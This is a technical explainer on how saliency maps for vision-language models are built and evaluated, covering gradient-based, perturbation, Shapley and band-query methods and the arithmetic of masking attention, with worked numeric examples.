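The method chooses the s that minimizes the squared difference between A and sE. Suppose the raw map A for "fork" scores 0.6 on the plate and 0.5 on the fork, and the map E for "plate", the only earlier word, scores 0.9 and 0.1. The best s is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.72. Subtracting sE from A leaves −0.05 on the plate, which becomes 0, and 0.43 on the fork.

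The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In "What colour is the cup?", the word "cup" comes before the answer "red", and the maps for both words should highlight the same patches. If the two maps had exactly the same shape, the subtraction would leave nothing for "red". Li and colleagues show examples in which colour words keep clear maps, so the overlap is not always complete. But a blank area on a refined map may mean either that the area was unrelated to the word or that the subtraction removed it because an earlier word's map also highlighted it.

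A filter then removes isolated bright cells. It ranks the nine scores in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, with the most weight on the middle ranks. A small cup that fills only one cell could disappear along with the noise.

On captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the overlap between the maps of object words and the objects' true outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. Li and colleagues also score function words such as "is" and "the", which score higher when less of the word's map lights up. TAM raised this score from 51.9% to 68.4%. Rollout highlighted almost nothing, so it scored 96.5% on function words but only 5.7% on objects.

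The function-word score is based on the assumption that a model doesn't need the image to write those words, which isn't always true. For example, whether a model writes "is" or "are" can depend on how many cups are in the picture. Shen (2025) observes in *GLIMPSE* that function words can strongly affect what a model writes next and often have clear, meaningful maps.

Both scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests are unsuitable for VLMs, because masking part of the image changes the model's text. A program can avoid this problem by feeding the original answer back to the model, word by word, and measuring how likely each word is with the altered image. Shen and Xing and colleagues both do this.

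### From word maps to a map of the whole answer

Suppose the model answers "The cup is red", and each word has a map with just two areas, the cup and the wall.

| Word | Score on cup | Score on wall | Weight in the combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| cup | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

A plain average gives the cup 0.55 and the wall 0.45. Using the weights in the last column raises the cup to 0.83 and lowers the wall to 0.17. So the choice of weights can matter as much as the way a method makes each word's map.

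Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, set the weights by comparing gradients. For each answer token t, they find the largest gradient for any attention weight on an image token and the largest for any weight on a text token, over all heads and layers. The token's weight is

δ_t = max(0, largest image gradient − largest text gradient)

A word gets no weight if its logit is more sensitive to attention to the text than to attention to the image. The method filters heads in a similar way. It uses the largest gradient because an average would favour objects that cover many patches, such as the sky, over small ones, such as a tennis ball. It makes each word's map by adding up the gradients from the remaining heads in all layers, without multiplying them by the attention weights. The map can therefore highlight a patch that received little attention, if more attention to it would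 have raised the word's logit.

Bousselham and colleagues tested the two filters on questions whose answers had labels marking the words that describe the image. The filters raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12. However, the model may have got some of the marked words from its language prior rather than the image.

GLIMPSE starts from the same products of attention and positive gradients as Chefer and colleagues' method, but weights the heads and layers instead of treating them equally. Within each layer, a head counts for more if its attention is concentrated where its gradients are positive. The weight of layer ℓ is

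α_ℓ = g_ℓ s_ℓ / Σ_k g_k s_k

where g_ℓ is the total size of the layer's gradients and s_ℓ grows exponentially with depth. Shen then combines the maps of the answer tokens with the weights

β_t = p_t a_t / Σ_k p_k a_k

where p_t is the probability that the model gave token t, and a_t is the token's average relevance to the words of the prompt. The final map is the sum of the word maps, each multiplied by its β.

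A token can have a high p_t without depending on the image. After "Sub", for example, the token "way" may be nearly certain whatever the picture shows. GLIMPSE gives such a token a high confidence factor, but the comparison in DEX-AR should give it little weight. Xing and colleagues select answer tokens by how much less likely they become when the image is blurred.

Weighting by confidence can also hide a mistake. In one of Shen's examples, the model listed the food in some dishes and included noodles that weren't there. The model had low confidence in "noodles", so that word's map contributed little to the combined map. This gives a cleaner picture of the answer as a whole, but anyone investigating the mistake has to look at the map for "noodles" separately.

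In a long answer, image evidence can also reach the last word through earlier ones. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which evidence from an officer's cap passes through words such as "wearing" and "badge". When they counted only direct contributions, a key patch on the cap ranked 164th out of 176. It ranked 51st when they followed the strongest path and 2nd when they added up all paths.

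Their method, VTRACE, builds a matrix W of direct contributions between tokens. Each entry combines an attention weight with how closely the source token's value vector matches the change that attention made to the receiving token. Before comparing them, the method subtracts the average value vector of all the image tokens, or of all the text tokens, so that a token gets no credit for content that the others share. After scaling W so that its largest entry is about 1, it sums over paths of every length:

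R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

γ sets the weight given to longer paths. The sum is finite because each step leads to a later token. The cap's higher ranking shows how much the choice of paths can change a map, but the example assumes that the cap was what mattered.

Yuan and colleagues also address how much the image mattered compared with the text. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two earlier methods put no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens. Many of those places went to option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE hides the image, the text and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls each time. If the falls are D_I, D_T and D_IT, the image's contribution is

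φ_I = ½(D_I + D_IT − D_T)

Suppose hiding the image lowers the answer's score by 3, hiding the text lowers it by 2, and hiding both lowers it by 6. The image contributes ½(3 + 6 − 2) = 3.5 and the text contributes the other 2.5, so the image's share is 58%. Multiplying the image scores by a constant to match this share keeps the pattern on the picture the same, but restores information that a heat map loses when it is rescaled to sum to 1 over the image.

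### Agreement with human attention

Shen compared GLIMPSE's maps with VQA-HAT, a collection of heat maps that people made for questions about images. Shen tested Qwen2.5-VL 32B on open-ended questions with maps from at least three people, and averaged the human maps for each question. The comparison used two measures. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the parts of the image. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the model map's average score where human attention was highest, in standard deviations above that map's mean.

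| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

GLIMPSE agrees best with people, but its rank correlation of 0.250 is still weak. Its lead also depends heavily on how it weights the word maps, which Shen averaged equally for every other method. Without those weights, GLIMPSE's correlation fell to 0.182, barely above the 0.171 that Chefer and colleagues' method reached with the last 12 layers. Its NSS fell to 0.780, which is still a clear lead.

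The preference for deep layers matters even more. At the setting Shen used, s_ℓ is about 55 times larger for a layer 20 layers deeper. Removing this factor lowered the NSS to −0.210 and the correlation to −0.167. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results, which probably favors GLIMPSE somewhat in the comparison.

These results measure plausibility, and Shen acknowledges that agreement with people doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For one question, about the type of tennis court in a photograph, people focused on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines. The model answered correctly, and the surface is arguably better evidence than the player.

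The choice of method can even reverse the result. Using maps made by blurring parts of the image, Xing and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.20 with human attention on VQA-HAT for two LLaVA models. Shen argues that this blurring method favours small, scattered regions and that VLMs are not inherently misaligned with human attention. But Shen tested a different model, possibly on different questions, so we can't judge from either result how closely VLMs in general match human attention.

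### When the methods fail or do not apply

Like attention maps, these methods need access to the model's internals. GLIMPSE needs gradients as well as attention weights, and TAM needs the final vectors of the image tokens. Even with full access, researchers have to replace some fast attention code because, as Li and colleagues note, it never returns the weights. GLIMPSE also runs one backward pass for each token of the answer, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes.

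Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose the logit of "red" rises as the attention weight on the cup goes from 0 to 0.20, then stays level. At the actual weight of 0.40, the gradient is zero, so the cup drops out of the map just as the table did. Yet the logit would fall sharply if the weight dropped to 0. A near-zero gradient can mean either that a region was irrelevant or that its effect had already leveled off.

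Gradients also can't pass through the choice of a word, because that choice is discrete. If a model writes "The cup is red, so the answer is red", the gradient for the last word can reach the vector of the first "red", but it can't go back through the model's choice of that word over "blue".

A model's design can also rule out a method. Xing and colleagues could not apply Chefer and colleagues' method to Cambrian because some of Cambrian's encoders are not transformers and lack the attention matrices the method requires, but they could still run Grad-CAM. Some models cut large images into tiles. If ordinary image software does the cutting, gradients can't pass through it to the original pixels, so Xing and colleagues had to rewrite that step for their own maps.

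GLIMPSE and TAM avoid both problems by stopping at the image tokens, but their maps can't correct for how the encoder mixes information between patches.

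## How is a map made by altering the image and watching the answer?

A program can also make a saliency map without using the model's attention weights or gradients. It changes the image, runs the model again and records how the answer changes. Regions get high scores if the answer depends on them.

The first change to try is removing all the detail from the picture. If the model is still just as likely to give the same answer, no region should get a high score.

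### Does the answer need the image?

Xing and colleagues measure this with a log-likelihood ratio (LLR). It compares the probability of the model's original answer given the real image with its probability given a fully blurred one. For an answer a,

LLR = log P(a | image, question) − log P(a | blurred image, question)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's LLR is the sum of its tokens' LLRs. Suppose the answer is "The cup is red". If blurring lowers the probability of "red" from 0.90 to 0.30, that token's LLR is log 3, or about 1.10. If the probability of "is" drops from 0.99 to 0.98, its LLR is only 0.01. Computing the probabilities for the blurred image takes a single run of the model, because the answer has already been generated.

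The token values also show which words a map should explain. Xing and colleagues keep the tokens whose LLR is above a threshold. They always leave out the first token, which often loses probability because it sets the structure of the sentence. The number that their map explains is then

f = Σ log P(a_k | earlier tokens, image, question)

where the sum covers only the tokens they kept. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 named Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture. With the picture blurred, it named Vincent van Gogh. But "ardo" and "inci" hardly lost any probability when the team fed back the original answer, since the start of the name had already settled them.

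A 30% relative fall in an answer's probability corresponds to an LLR of 0.36. On MMVP, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability, and another 16.3% lost 30–70%. On CV-Bench, a set of 2,638 hand-checked questions, the figures were 8.9% and 18.5%. Cambrian's were 1.1% and 2.3%. Some of the gap between models may come from the length of their answers, because small losses compound across tokens. If each token of a ten-token answer loses 5% of its probability, the whole answer loses 40%.

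Before comparing maps, Xing and colleagues kept only the questions that all three of their models answered clearly more confidently with the image than without it. This left 35% of the questions in MMVP and 34% in CV-Bench, so their results apply only to questions on which every model used the image.

*AnswerMap* uses a simpler test that needs no probabilities. It removes the whole image and checks whether the answer changes. This misses cases where the model becomes less sure but still gives the same answer.

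### Hiding parts of the picture

Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a picture while monitoring a classifier's output, to find out whether the classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. On an 8 × 8 grid, the same idea works for a VLM as follows:

1. Run the model on the full image and record the probability p of its answer.
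2. Paint cell i grey.
3. Feed the same answer back to the model and record its new probability p_i.
4. Give the cell a score of p − p_i, restore it, and move on to the next cell.

An 8 × 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for the full image and one for each cell. A 16 × 16 grid would take 257. In *AnswerMap*, an 8 × 8 map took 1.8 seconds with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 5.9 seconds with the 30-billion version, on one data-centre GPU.

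Occlusion measures whether each cell is necessary for the answer, because each run removes one cell and leaves everything else in place. It therefore misses redundant evidence, such as the two identical speed-limit signs in the street scene. A single object can cause the same problem. If a cup covers four cells, painting one of them grey leaves most of the cup visible, and the probability of "red" may fall only from 0.98 to 0.97. Larger cells would hide more of the cup, but the map would be coarser.

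Hiding several regions together gets around this. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do it with random masks. Their program fills a small grid with ones and zeros at random, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, and shifts it by a random distance. It then multiplies the picture by this mask, which darkens the areas near zero, and records the model's output. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

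S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) M_i(λ)

where I is the image, M_i is mask number i, f is the model's output, and E[M(λ)] is the average value of the masks at that pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore the smoothing, this is simply the average output over the masks that keep the pixel.

Suppose each mask keeps each region with probability ½, and the model gives "30" a probability of 1 if at least one sign is visible and 0 otherwise.

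| Region | Occlusion score | RISE score |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 0 | 1 |
| Second sign | 0 | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.75 |

Every mask that keeps the first sign gives an output of 1, so that sign scores 1. Three quarters of the masks that keep the wall also keep at least one sign, so the wall scores 0.75 even though it is irrelevant. A region's importance on a RISE map therefore depends on how far its score is above those of other regions.

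Petsiuk and colleagues start from small grids because masking each pixel independently would allow 2^(HW) different masks for an image of H × W pixels. Scattered changes to single pixels can also cause large, unjustified changes in a model's output. RISE still needs many model runs, 4,000 to 8,000 per map according to *AnswerMap*, which would take about two to four minutes at the speed of the 4-billion-parameter model above. Using fewer masks makes the map noisier, and halving the noise takes four times as many masks.

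The method was designed for image classifiers, but it works with any model that gives a score for an altered picture. For a VLM, f can be the probability of the answer, so each output gets its own map. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a classifier reported a cow in a picture of sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep.

### Searching for the best mask

If gradients are available, a program can use them to search for a good mask instead of trying thousands at random. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes two such methods. I-GOS looks for a mask that lowers the classifier's score for a class. iGOS++ also aims for the hidden region to produce a high score when shown alone. On chest X-rays, iGOS++ revealed that a COVID-19 classifier sometimes relied on characters printed on the image, whereas Grad-CAM's coarser map had only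 highlighted the chest.

Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++ to VLMs. Their mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and it blends the image I with its blurred version Ĩ:

Φ(M) = M ⊙ I + (1 − M) ⊙ Ĩ

A value of 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it with the blurred one. The program then looks for the mask that minimises

f(Φ(M)) − f(Φ(1 − M)) + g(M)

The first term is low if blurring the marked region makes the answer unlikely. The second term rewards masks that keep the answer likely when everything outside the marked region is blurred. Low values of M mark the important pixels, so a heat map would show 1 − M.

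The penalty g(M) keeps the marked region small and smooth. It also includes a term that fades during the search, which makes the problem easier at the start and lowers the risk of settling on a poor mask. At each step, the program runs the model on both blended images, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to each mask value, and adjusts the mask.

With the two speed-limit signs, blurring only one would leave the answer "30" likely, so the first term would stay high. Blurring both would lower it, and the two signs alone would still support the answer. The best mask therefore covers both signs, unless the penalty for the extra area is too large.

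The search took 7.4 seconds per sample on average. A version with separate masks for the two goals took 19.1 seconds and scored slightly better. Neither version is much use when the answer is about as likely with the blurred image as with the real one, because f hardly changes no matter what the mask covers. Xing and colleagues recommend other methods for those cases.

They also used their maps to compare models of different sizes and designs. Changing the vision encoder had a statistically significant effect on where the models focused (p = 0.0008), while changing the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121). A small effect of size is still possible, but the maps looked similar for versions of LLaVA-OneVision from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

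### Dividing the credit between objects

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduces PixelSHAP, which scores whole objects instead of cells. PixelSHAP uses one model to detect the objects in a picture and another to outline them. It hides different combinations of objects, gets a new answer each time, and measures how similar that answer is to the original. It does this by turning each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

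The score is a Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff between players. With n objects, the score of object i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of objects without i, |S| is the number of objects in the set, and v(S) is the similarity when only the objects in S are visible. This is the average difference that revealing object i makes, over every order in which the objects could be revealed.

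Suppose a picture shows a cup and a spoon, and the question is "What is on the table?".

| Visible objects | Answer | Similarity to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Nothing" | 0.2 |
| Cup | "A cup" | 0.8 |
| Spoon | "A spoon" | 0.5 |
| Cup and spoon | "A cup and a spoon" | 1.0 |

Revealing the cup first raises the similarity by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and revealing it after the spoon adds 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The cup's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.55. The spoon adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

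Shapley values can also handle redundant evidence. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 with both speed-limit signs hidden and 1.0 with either or both visible. The first sign revealed adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each sign gets 0.4 when averaged over both orders.

The exact calculation needs an answer for every combination of objects, or 1,024 answers for ten objects. PixelSHAP therefore uses a shortcut from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which scores the words of a text prompt. The shortcut tests each combination that leaves out a single item, plus a random sample of other combinations. An item's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

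With too few random combinations, however, the shortcut turns back into occlusion. Let s_i be the similarity after removing only item i, and let T be the sum of these values over all n items. If the program makes only single removals, then

score_i = (T − s_i) / (n − 1) − s_i

The score depends on i only through s_i, so it gives the same ranking as occluding each object in turn. In the street scene, removing any one object leaves a sign visible, so every s_i is 1 and every score is zero.

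This matters in practice because Goldshmidt says that PixelSHAP needs only slightly more answers than there are objects. His evidence is a 92% correlation between single removals and exact Shapley values, which comes from TokenSHAP's work on text prompts. The average correlation could be high even if the method fails on pictures with duplicate objects. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding a few random combinations could introduce noise without much benefit. The results became more accurate than those from single removals alone once the sample reached about 40% of all combinations, or roughly 400 answers for ten objects.

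PixelSHAP took between 15 and 74 seconds per image, depending on the VLM. To test it, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write questions about photographs and name the one object that each question required. With the best way of hiding objects, PixelSHAP ranked that object first 67% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 61% for GPT-4o and 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Choosing the most central object was right 37% of the time. This tests plausibility, since GPT-4o decided which object should matter.

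The method also can't score anything the detector misses, so a clay tennis court might get no score even if the model identified it by its surface. The similarity measure can be misleading too, because "The cup is red" and "The cup is blue" may have similar embeddings even though they contradict each other.

### Asking about one strip at a time

AnswerMap shows the model parts of the picture by themselves instead of hiding them. It works in four steps:

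1. Cut the picture into K horizontal bands, and separately into K vertical bands.
2. Show the model one band without the rest of the picture, and ask whether the thing in the query is present. The model must answer "Yes" or "No".
3. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the first token of the answer, and rescale them to sum to 1.
4. Give each cell the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and its column.

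The score for row i and column j is M_ij = p_i^row · p_j^col. An 8 × 8 map takes 8 + 8 = 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. In *AnswerMap*, this took 0.41 seconds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 1.25 seconds on the 30-billion version, more than four times as fast as occlusion on both.

These scores measure sufficiency, or whether a band alone is enough for the model to recognise the thing in the query. Each band containing a speed-limit sign can get a confident "yes" whether or not there is another sign elsewhere, so redundancy doesn't hide any of the signs.

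Multiplying rows by columns creates a different problem. Suppose a picture has one cup in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for each band with a cup and 0.1 for the others.

| | Left column (0.9) | Middle column (0.1) | Right column (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | **0.81** | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Middle row (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
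| Bottom row (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.09 | **0.81** |

The cups are in the bold cells, but the other two corners score just as high. The answers show which rows and columns contain a cup, but not which row goes with which column. If both cups were in the same row, the empty corners would not score as high as the cups.

Thinner bands locate things more precisely but may show too little for the model to recognise anything. One solution is to make maps with different grids, such as 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, enlarge them to the same size, and multiply them. A region then scores high only if it scores high in both maps. These two grids share no internal boundaries, so the combined map has seven strips in each direction and takes 16 runs in total. Multiplying does not remove the false corners, because each map still has them.

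A more basic limitation is that AnswerMap relies on new questions about each band, so it doesn't directly show what the model used for its original answer. In the white cup example, the model answers "white" even when someone paints over the cup. If a program asks where the cup is, the model can still recognise it in the right row and column, so the map will have a bright spot on the cup even though the original answer came from a language prior.

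*AnswerMap* says that reliance on the image is guaranteed "by construction", but this applies only to answers calculated from the map, such as an object's location. Every band comes with the same question, so a language prior can't favour one band over another. The guarantee doesn't cover answers the model gives in words. The map's highest score was no better than chance at predicting whether such an answer had needed the image, so a separate check with the image removed is still necessary.

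### Which methods work on closed models?

Companies usually offer closed models through an API, a service that accepts an image and a prompt and returns the answer. Some also return the answer's token probabilities, but users can't see attention weights or gradients.

| Method | Runs per map | Output needed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | Probability of the answer |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | Probability of the answer |
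| Optimised mask | Repeated runs with gradients | Probabilities and gradients |
| PixelSHAP | Slightly more than the number of objects | Text |
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 grid | 16 | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" |

The optimised mask is therefore limited to models that people can run themselves. Occlusion and RISE don't need the model's internals, but an API may only return probabilities for text that the model has just generated. In that case, a program can track the probability of a one-word answer across the altered images, but it can't feed a long answer back and score it word by word. PixelSHAP avoids this problem by comparing the text of the answers, so Goldshmidt could run it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

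AnswerMap needs only the probabilities for the first token. *AnswerMap* runs the method on GPT-6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI, using a picture of two trucks and the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". An 8 × 8 map took 16 API calls and spread over both trucks, which stood in the same rows. Combining several grids took 58 calls and narrowed the map to the truck in the query. The program cuts the bands from the picture before sending them, so it doesn't matter how the model divides images into tiles or merges tokens. The run shows that the method is practical on a current closed model, but the paper gives only a few example maps for GPT-6-sol and no accuracy figures.

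### Do people depend on the same regions?

Researchers can show altered pictures to both people and models and compare the effects. For *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used an image generator to erase one object at a time from photographs and fill in the background, and human checkers looked for failed removals. This gave them 307 original scenes, each with three to six removable objects, and 1,306 altered versions.

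They asked 227 people and 19 VLMs to describe in one sentence what might be happening in each picture. No person saw two versions of the same scene. The score of an object, which the team calls its counterfactual semantic saliency, is

CSS(o) = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with and without object o

The team measured similarity by comparing text embeddings, as PixelSHAP does. They used the average scores from five people as the reference and tested how well the models and a separate group of people matched it.

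| | Same most important object | Agreement on the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 73% | 0.58 |
| VLMs | 57–65% | 0.37–0.51 |

The last column gives Kendall's tau, the share of object pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.58 means the rankings agree on about 79% of the pairs. Guessing the most important object at random would be right about 25% of the time, so the models were much closer to people than to chance.

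Compared with humans, the models based their descriptions more on large, central or visually striking objects and less on people in the scene. Models with a stronger bias toward large objects tended to agree less with humans about which object was most important (correlation magnitude 0.61 across models).

In one photograph, people treated a fishing rod as the most important object, but none of the 19 models did. When the rod was removed, people saw the remaining fishing equipment as a pile of rubbish. The models often inferred from the rest of the scene that someone had been fishing, and some described the rod as if it were still there. Like occlusion, this method measures whether an object is necessary, so a low score for the rod doesn't prove that a model ignored it in the original picture. The model may have used the rod when it was visible and inferred it from the scene when it was gone.

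Wen and colleagues also compared the scores with maps from inside Qwen3-VL-4B. The average Kendall's tau was −0.34 for raw attention and −0.30 for Grad-CAM, so the maps tended to rank objects in the opposite order. Part of the disagreement may come from how the team scored objects on those maps. They took the highest value inside each object's outline across all the words of the description, so one attention sink could make an unimportant object look important.

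In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) hid larger areas. They took 100 film frames showing complicated social situations and 100 ordinary photographs, and covered about a third of each picture with a black mask in three positions. Sixty people described the masked pictures, 20 for each position, and so did nine models released between 2017 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

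For each position, the researchers measured how similar the description was to one of the full picture. This gave three numbers for people and three for each model. They counted a "spatial dependence error" when the correlation between the model's numbers and the people's was more than two standard deviations below the usual correlation between people.

The newer models rarely missed, misidentified or invented objects, but they still made spatial dependence errors. Over the years, these errors had become less common on the film frames, while their rate on the ordinary photographs had stayed about the same. Spatial dependence errors also harmed the descriptions least. The average similarity to the best human description was 0.56 when a model made such an error, compared with 0.71 when it made no errors and 0.38 when it invented an object.

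A correlation based on three numbers is fragile, though. Suppose the similarities for people are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, and those for a model are 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. The correlation is −0.98, which would suggest that the model depends on the opposite regions from people. But the model's description barely changed whichever part was hidden, so the test gives little evidence about which region it used.

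## What happens to the model's attention when a region is masked?

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can hide part of a picture and record the attention weights as well as the answer. The attention shift is the change in the attention map between the original picture and the masked one. Because the weights have to sum to 1, hiding one region can raise the attention to others even if nothing else changes. Suppose someone hides the red cup in the kitchen photograph, and the answer token's attention to the table rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The table would get 0.33 just from removing the cup's tokens, so the rise doesn't show that the model relied more on the table to answer.

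### Three ways to hide a region

A program can paint over the cup's pixels before the encoder processes the picture. The model then recomputes every image token, but the number of tokens stays the same. The cup's tokens now describe a grey patch, and they still take up some of the model's attention. The tokens for the table and the window may change a little too, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

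Another option is to encode the original picture and delete the cup's image tokens before they enter the language model. The other image tokens are unchanged, so they keep any information about the cup that they picked up in the encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, use a variant: instead of deleting a token, they keep its place in the sequence and replace its vector with an average over the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The new vector has typical values but contains nothing specific to the picture.

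A program can also leave every token in place and block attention to some of them by subtracting a very large number from their scores before the softmax. Kadir and Sonntag subtract 10,000. Since e^−10,000 rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, the blocked tokens get no weight, and the softmax redistributes their weight among the other tokens. The program can block attention in every head and layer or only in a few.

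Blocking affects only the chosen reading tokens. If only the answer token loses access to the cup, the question tokens can still pass information about it to the answer token. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), the model still reached an F1 score of 0.4 when the answer tokens were blocked from the image (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). It failed completely when the question tokens were blocked instead.

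Blanking bright cells on a finished map differs from masking a region, because the model has already run. People do it to remove attention sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tests this by blanking every image token with more than 100 times the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly. In the models built on Qwen3, between 25% and 86% of the blanked tokens lay inside the box around the target object, so the blanking removed attention on the object the map was supposed to find.

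### What the softmax does by itself

The effect of masking on one head in one layer follows from the softmax formula. Let z_i be the score of token i, and let Z be the sum of e^(z_j) over all the tokens. Token i's attention weight is a_i = e^(z_i)/Z. If the masked region holds a total weight of a, removing it lowers the sum from Z to (1 − a)Z. Every other token keeps its own score, so

new a_i = a_i / (1 − a)

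Paint usually leaves the region with some attention. If it divides the exponentiated score of each of the region's tokens by r, the region contributes aZ/r to the sum instead of aZ. The other tokens then get

new a_i = a_i / (1 − a + a/r)

and the painted region keeps (a/r) / (1 − a + a/r). A value of r = 4 means that every score in the region fell by log 4, or about 1.39. As r grows, the result approaches removal. If r is below 1, the paint attracts more attention than the cup did.

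| | Original | Cup removed | Painted, r = 4 | Painted, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.40 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Table | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Window | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Text | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The table has twice the weight of the window in every column. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes the same property for attention sinks, where editing only the sink's score changes the sink's share of attention but preserves the ratios among the other tokens.

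The remaining input that already had the most weight gains the most. Masking the cup raises the text's weight by 0.17 and the table's by 0.13. Attention to the table rises by two thirds, but on the heat map it appears to more than double, from 0.27 to 0.57, because the map leaves out the text and rescales the rest.

This arithmetic also shifts the balance from image to text. *CAR* (2026), which deals with deleting image tokens to save computation, splits a head's output into an average of the text values and an average of the image values, each weighted by its share of the attention. Deleting image tokens doesn't change the text scores, so the text average stays the same. But the text's share grows, from 0.25 to 0.42 in the kitchen example. The model may therefore rely more on the question after masking, even though it scores the words the same way. *CAR* counters this by adding a bias to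 the scores of the remaining image tokens. In the example, adding 0.76 to each would bring the text's share back to 0.25.

### Looking for more than arithmetic

To find out whether a model turned to other evidence, we can compare the new weights with the ones that the formula predicts. Suppose that these are the results after the cup's removal:

| | Predicted | Observed | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
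| Table | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Window | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1.68 |
| Wall | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Text | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The window got half as much attention as the table before masking and almost as much after. That can't happen if only the cup's scores changed. Perhaps the model now attends to a reflection of the cup in the window.

Hiding any region might also have increased attention to the window. Masking a region of the same size elsewhere, such as a piece of bare wall, would test this. If the window's attention weight then stays close to the prediction, the extra attention is related to the cup.

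The control needs its own prediction because the expected rise depends on how much attention the hidden region held. If the piece of wall held only 0.02 of the attention, hiding it should raise the table's share from 0.20 to 0.204, while hiding the cup should raise it to 0.33. Both rises come from rescaling the remaining attention to sum to 1, but the rise for the cup is about 30 times larger, and someone who compared the two directly might mistake the difference for a response to the missing object.

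*Attend to Evidence* (2026) uses two kinds of control. For 1,000 examples in which people had marked the evidence, the researchers mask the evidence or, as a control, another region of the same area and shape. Separately, they suppress attention to the evidence and spread it over the remaining image tokens; the control suppresses an equal amount of attention elsewhere. They measure accuracy, but the same controls would suit a study of attention shifts.

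When tokens are blocked at several layers, the control should block tokens just as consistently across those layers. Kang and colleagues compared blocking attention sinks with blocking random tokens, which they drew separately at each layer. They list this as a limitation because the random blocks were less consistent across layers than the sink blocks. A random token blocked in one layer could therefore pass on its content in the next.

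### Where the one-layer calculation breaks down

The formula is exact only if the other tokens' scores stay the same. That holds in the first layer of the language model when a program removes or blocks the cup's tokens. The answer position's output from that layer no longer includes any content from the cup, so its query in the second layer changes, and so do its scores for every token. Question tokens that attended to the cup also change, as do image tokens that come after the cup in the sequence. These differences can build up across 30 layers.

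Painting over a region changes the tokens that the encoder produces for the rest of the picture, so the formula is not exact even in the first layer.

A small change shared by many tokens can also alter the attention ratios between them. *Beyond the Sink Token* finds that the keys of image and question tokens partly align with the sink's key, to different degrees. Shrinking the component along the sink's key changes how attention is divided among the tokens, as well as between them and the sink. If a mask shifts the tokens along this direction, some will gain attention at the expense of others for reasons that have little to do with the missing object.

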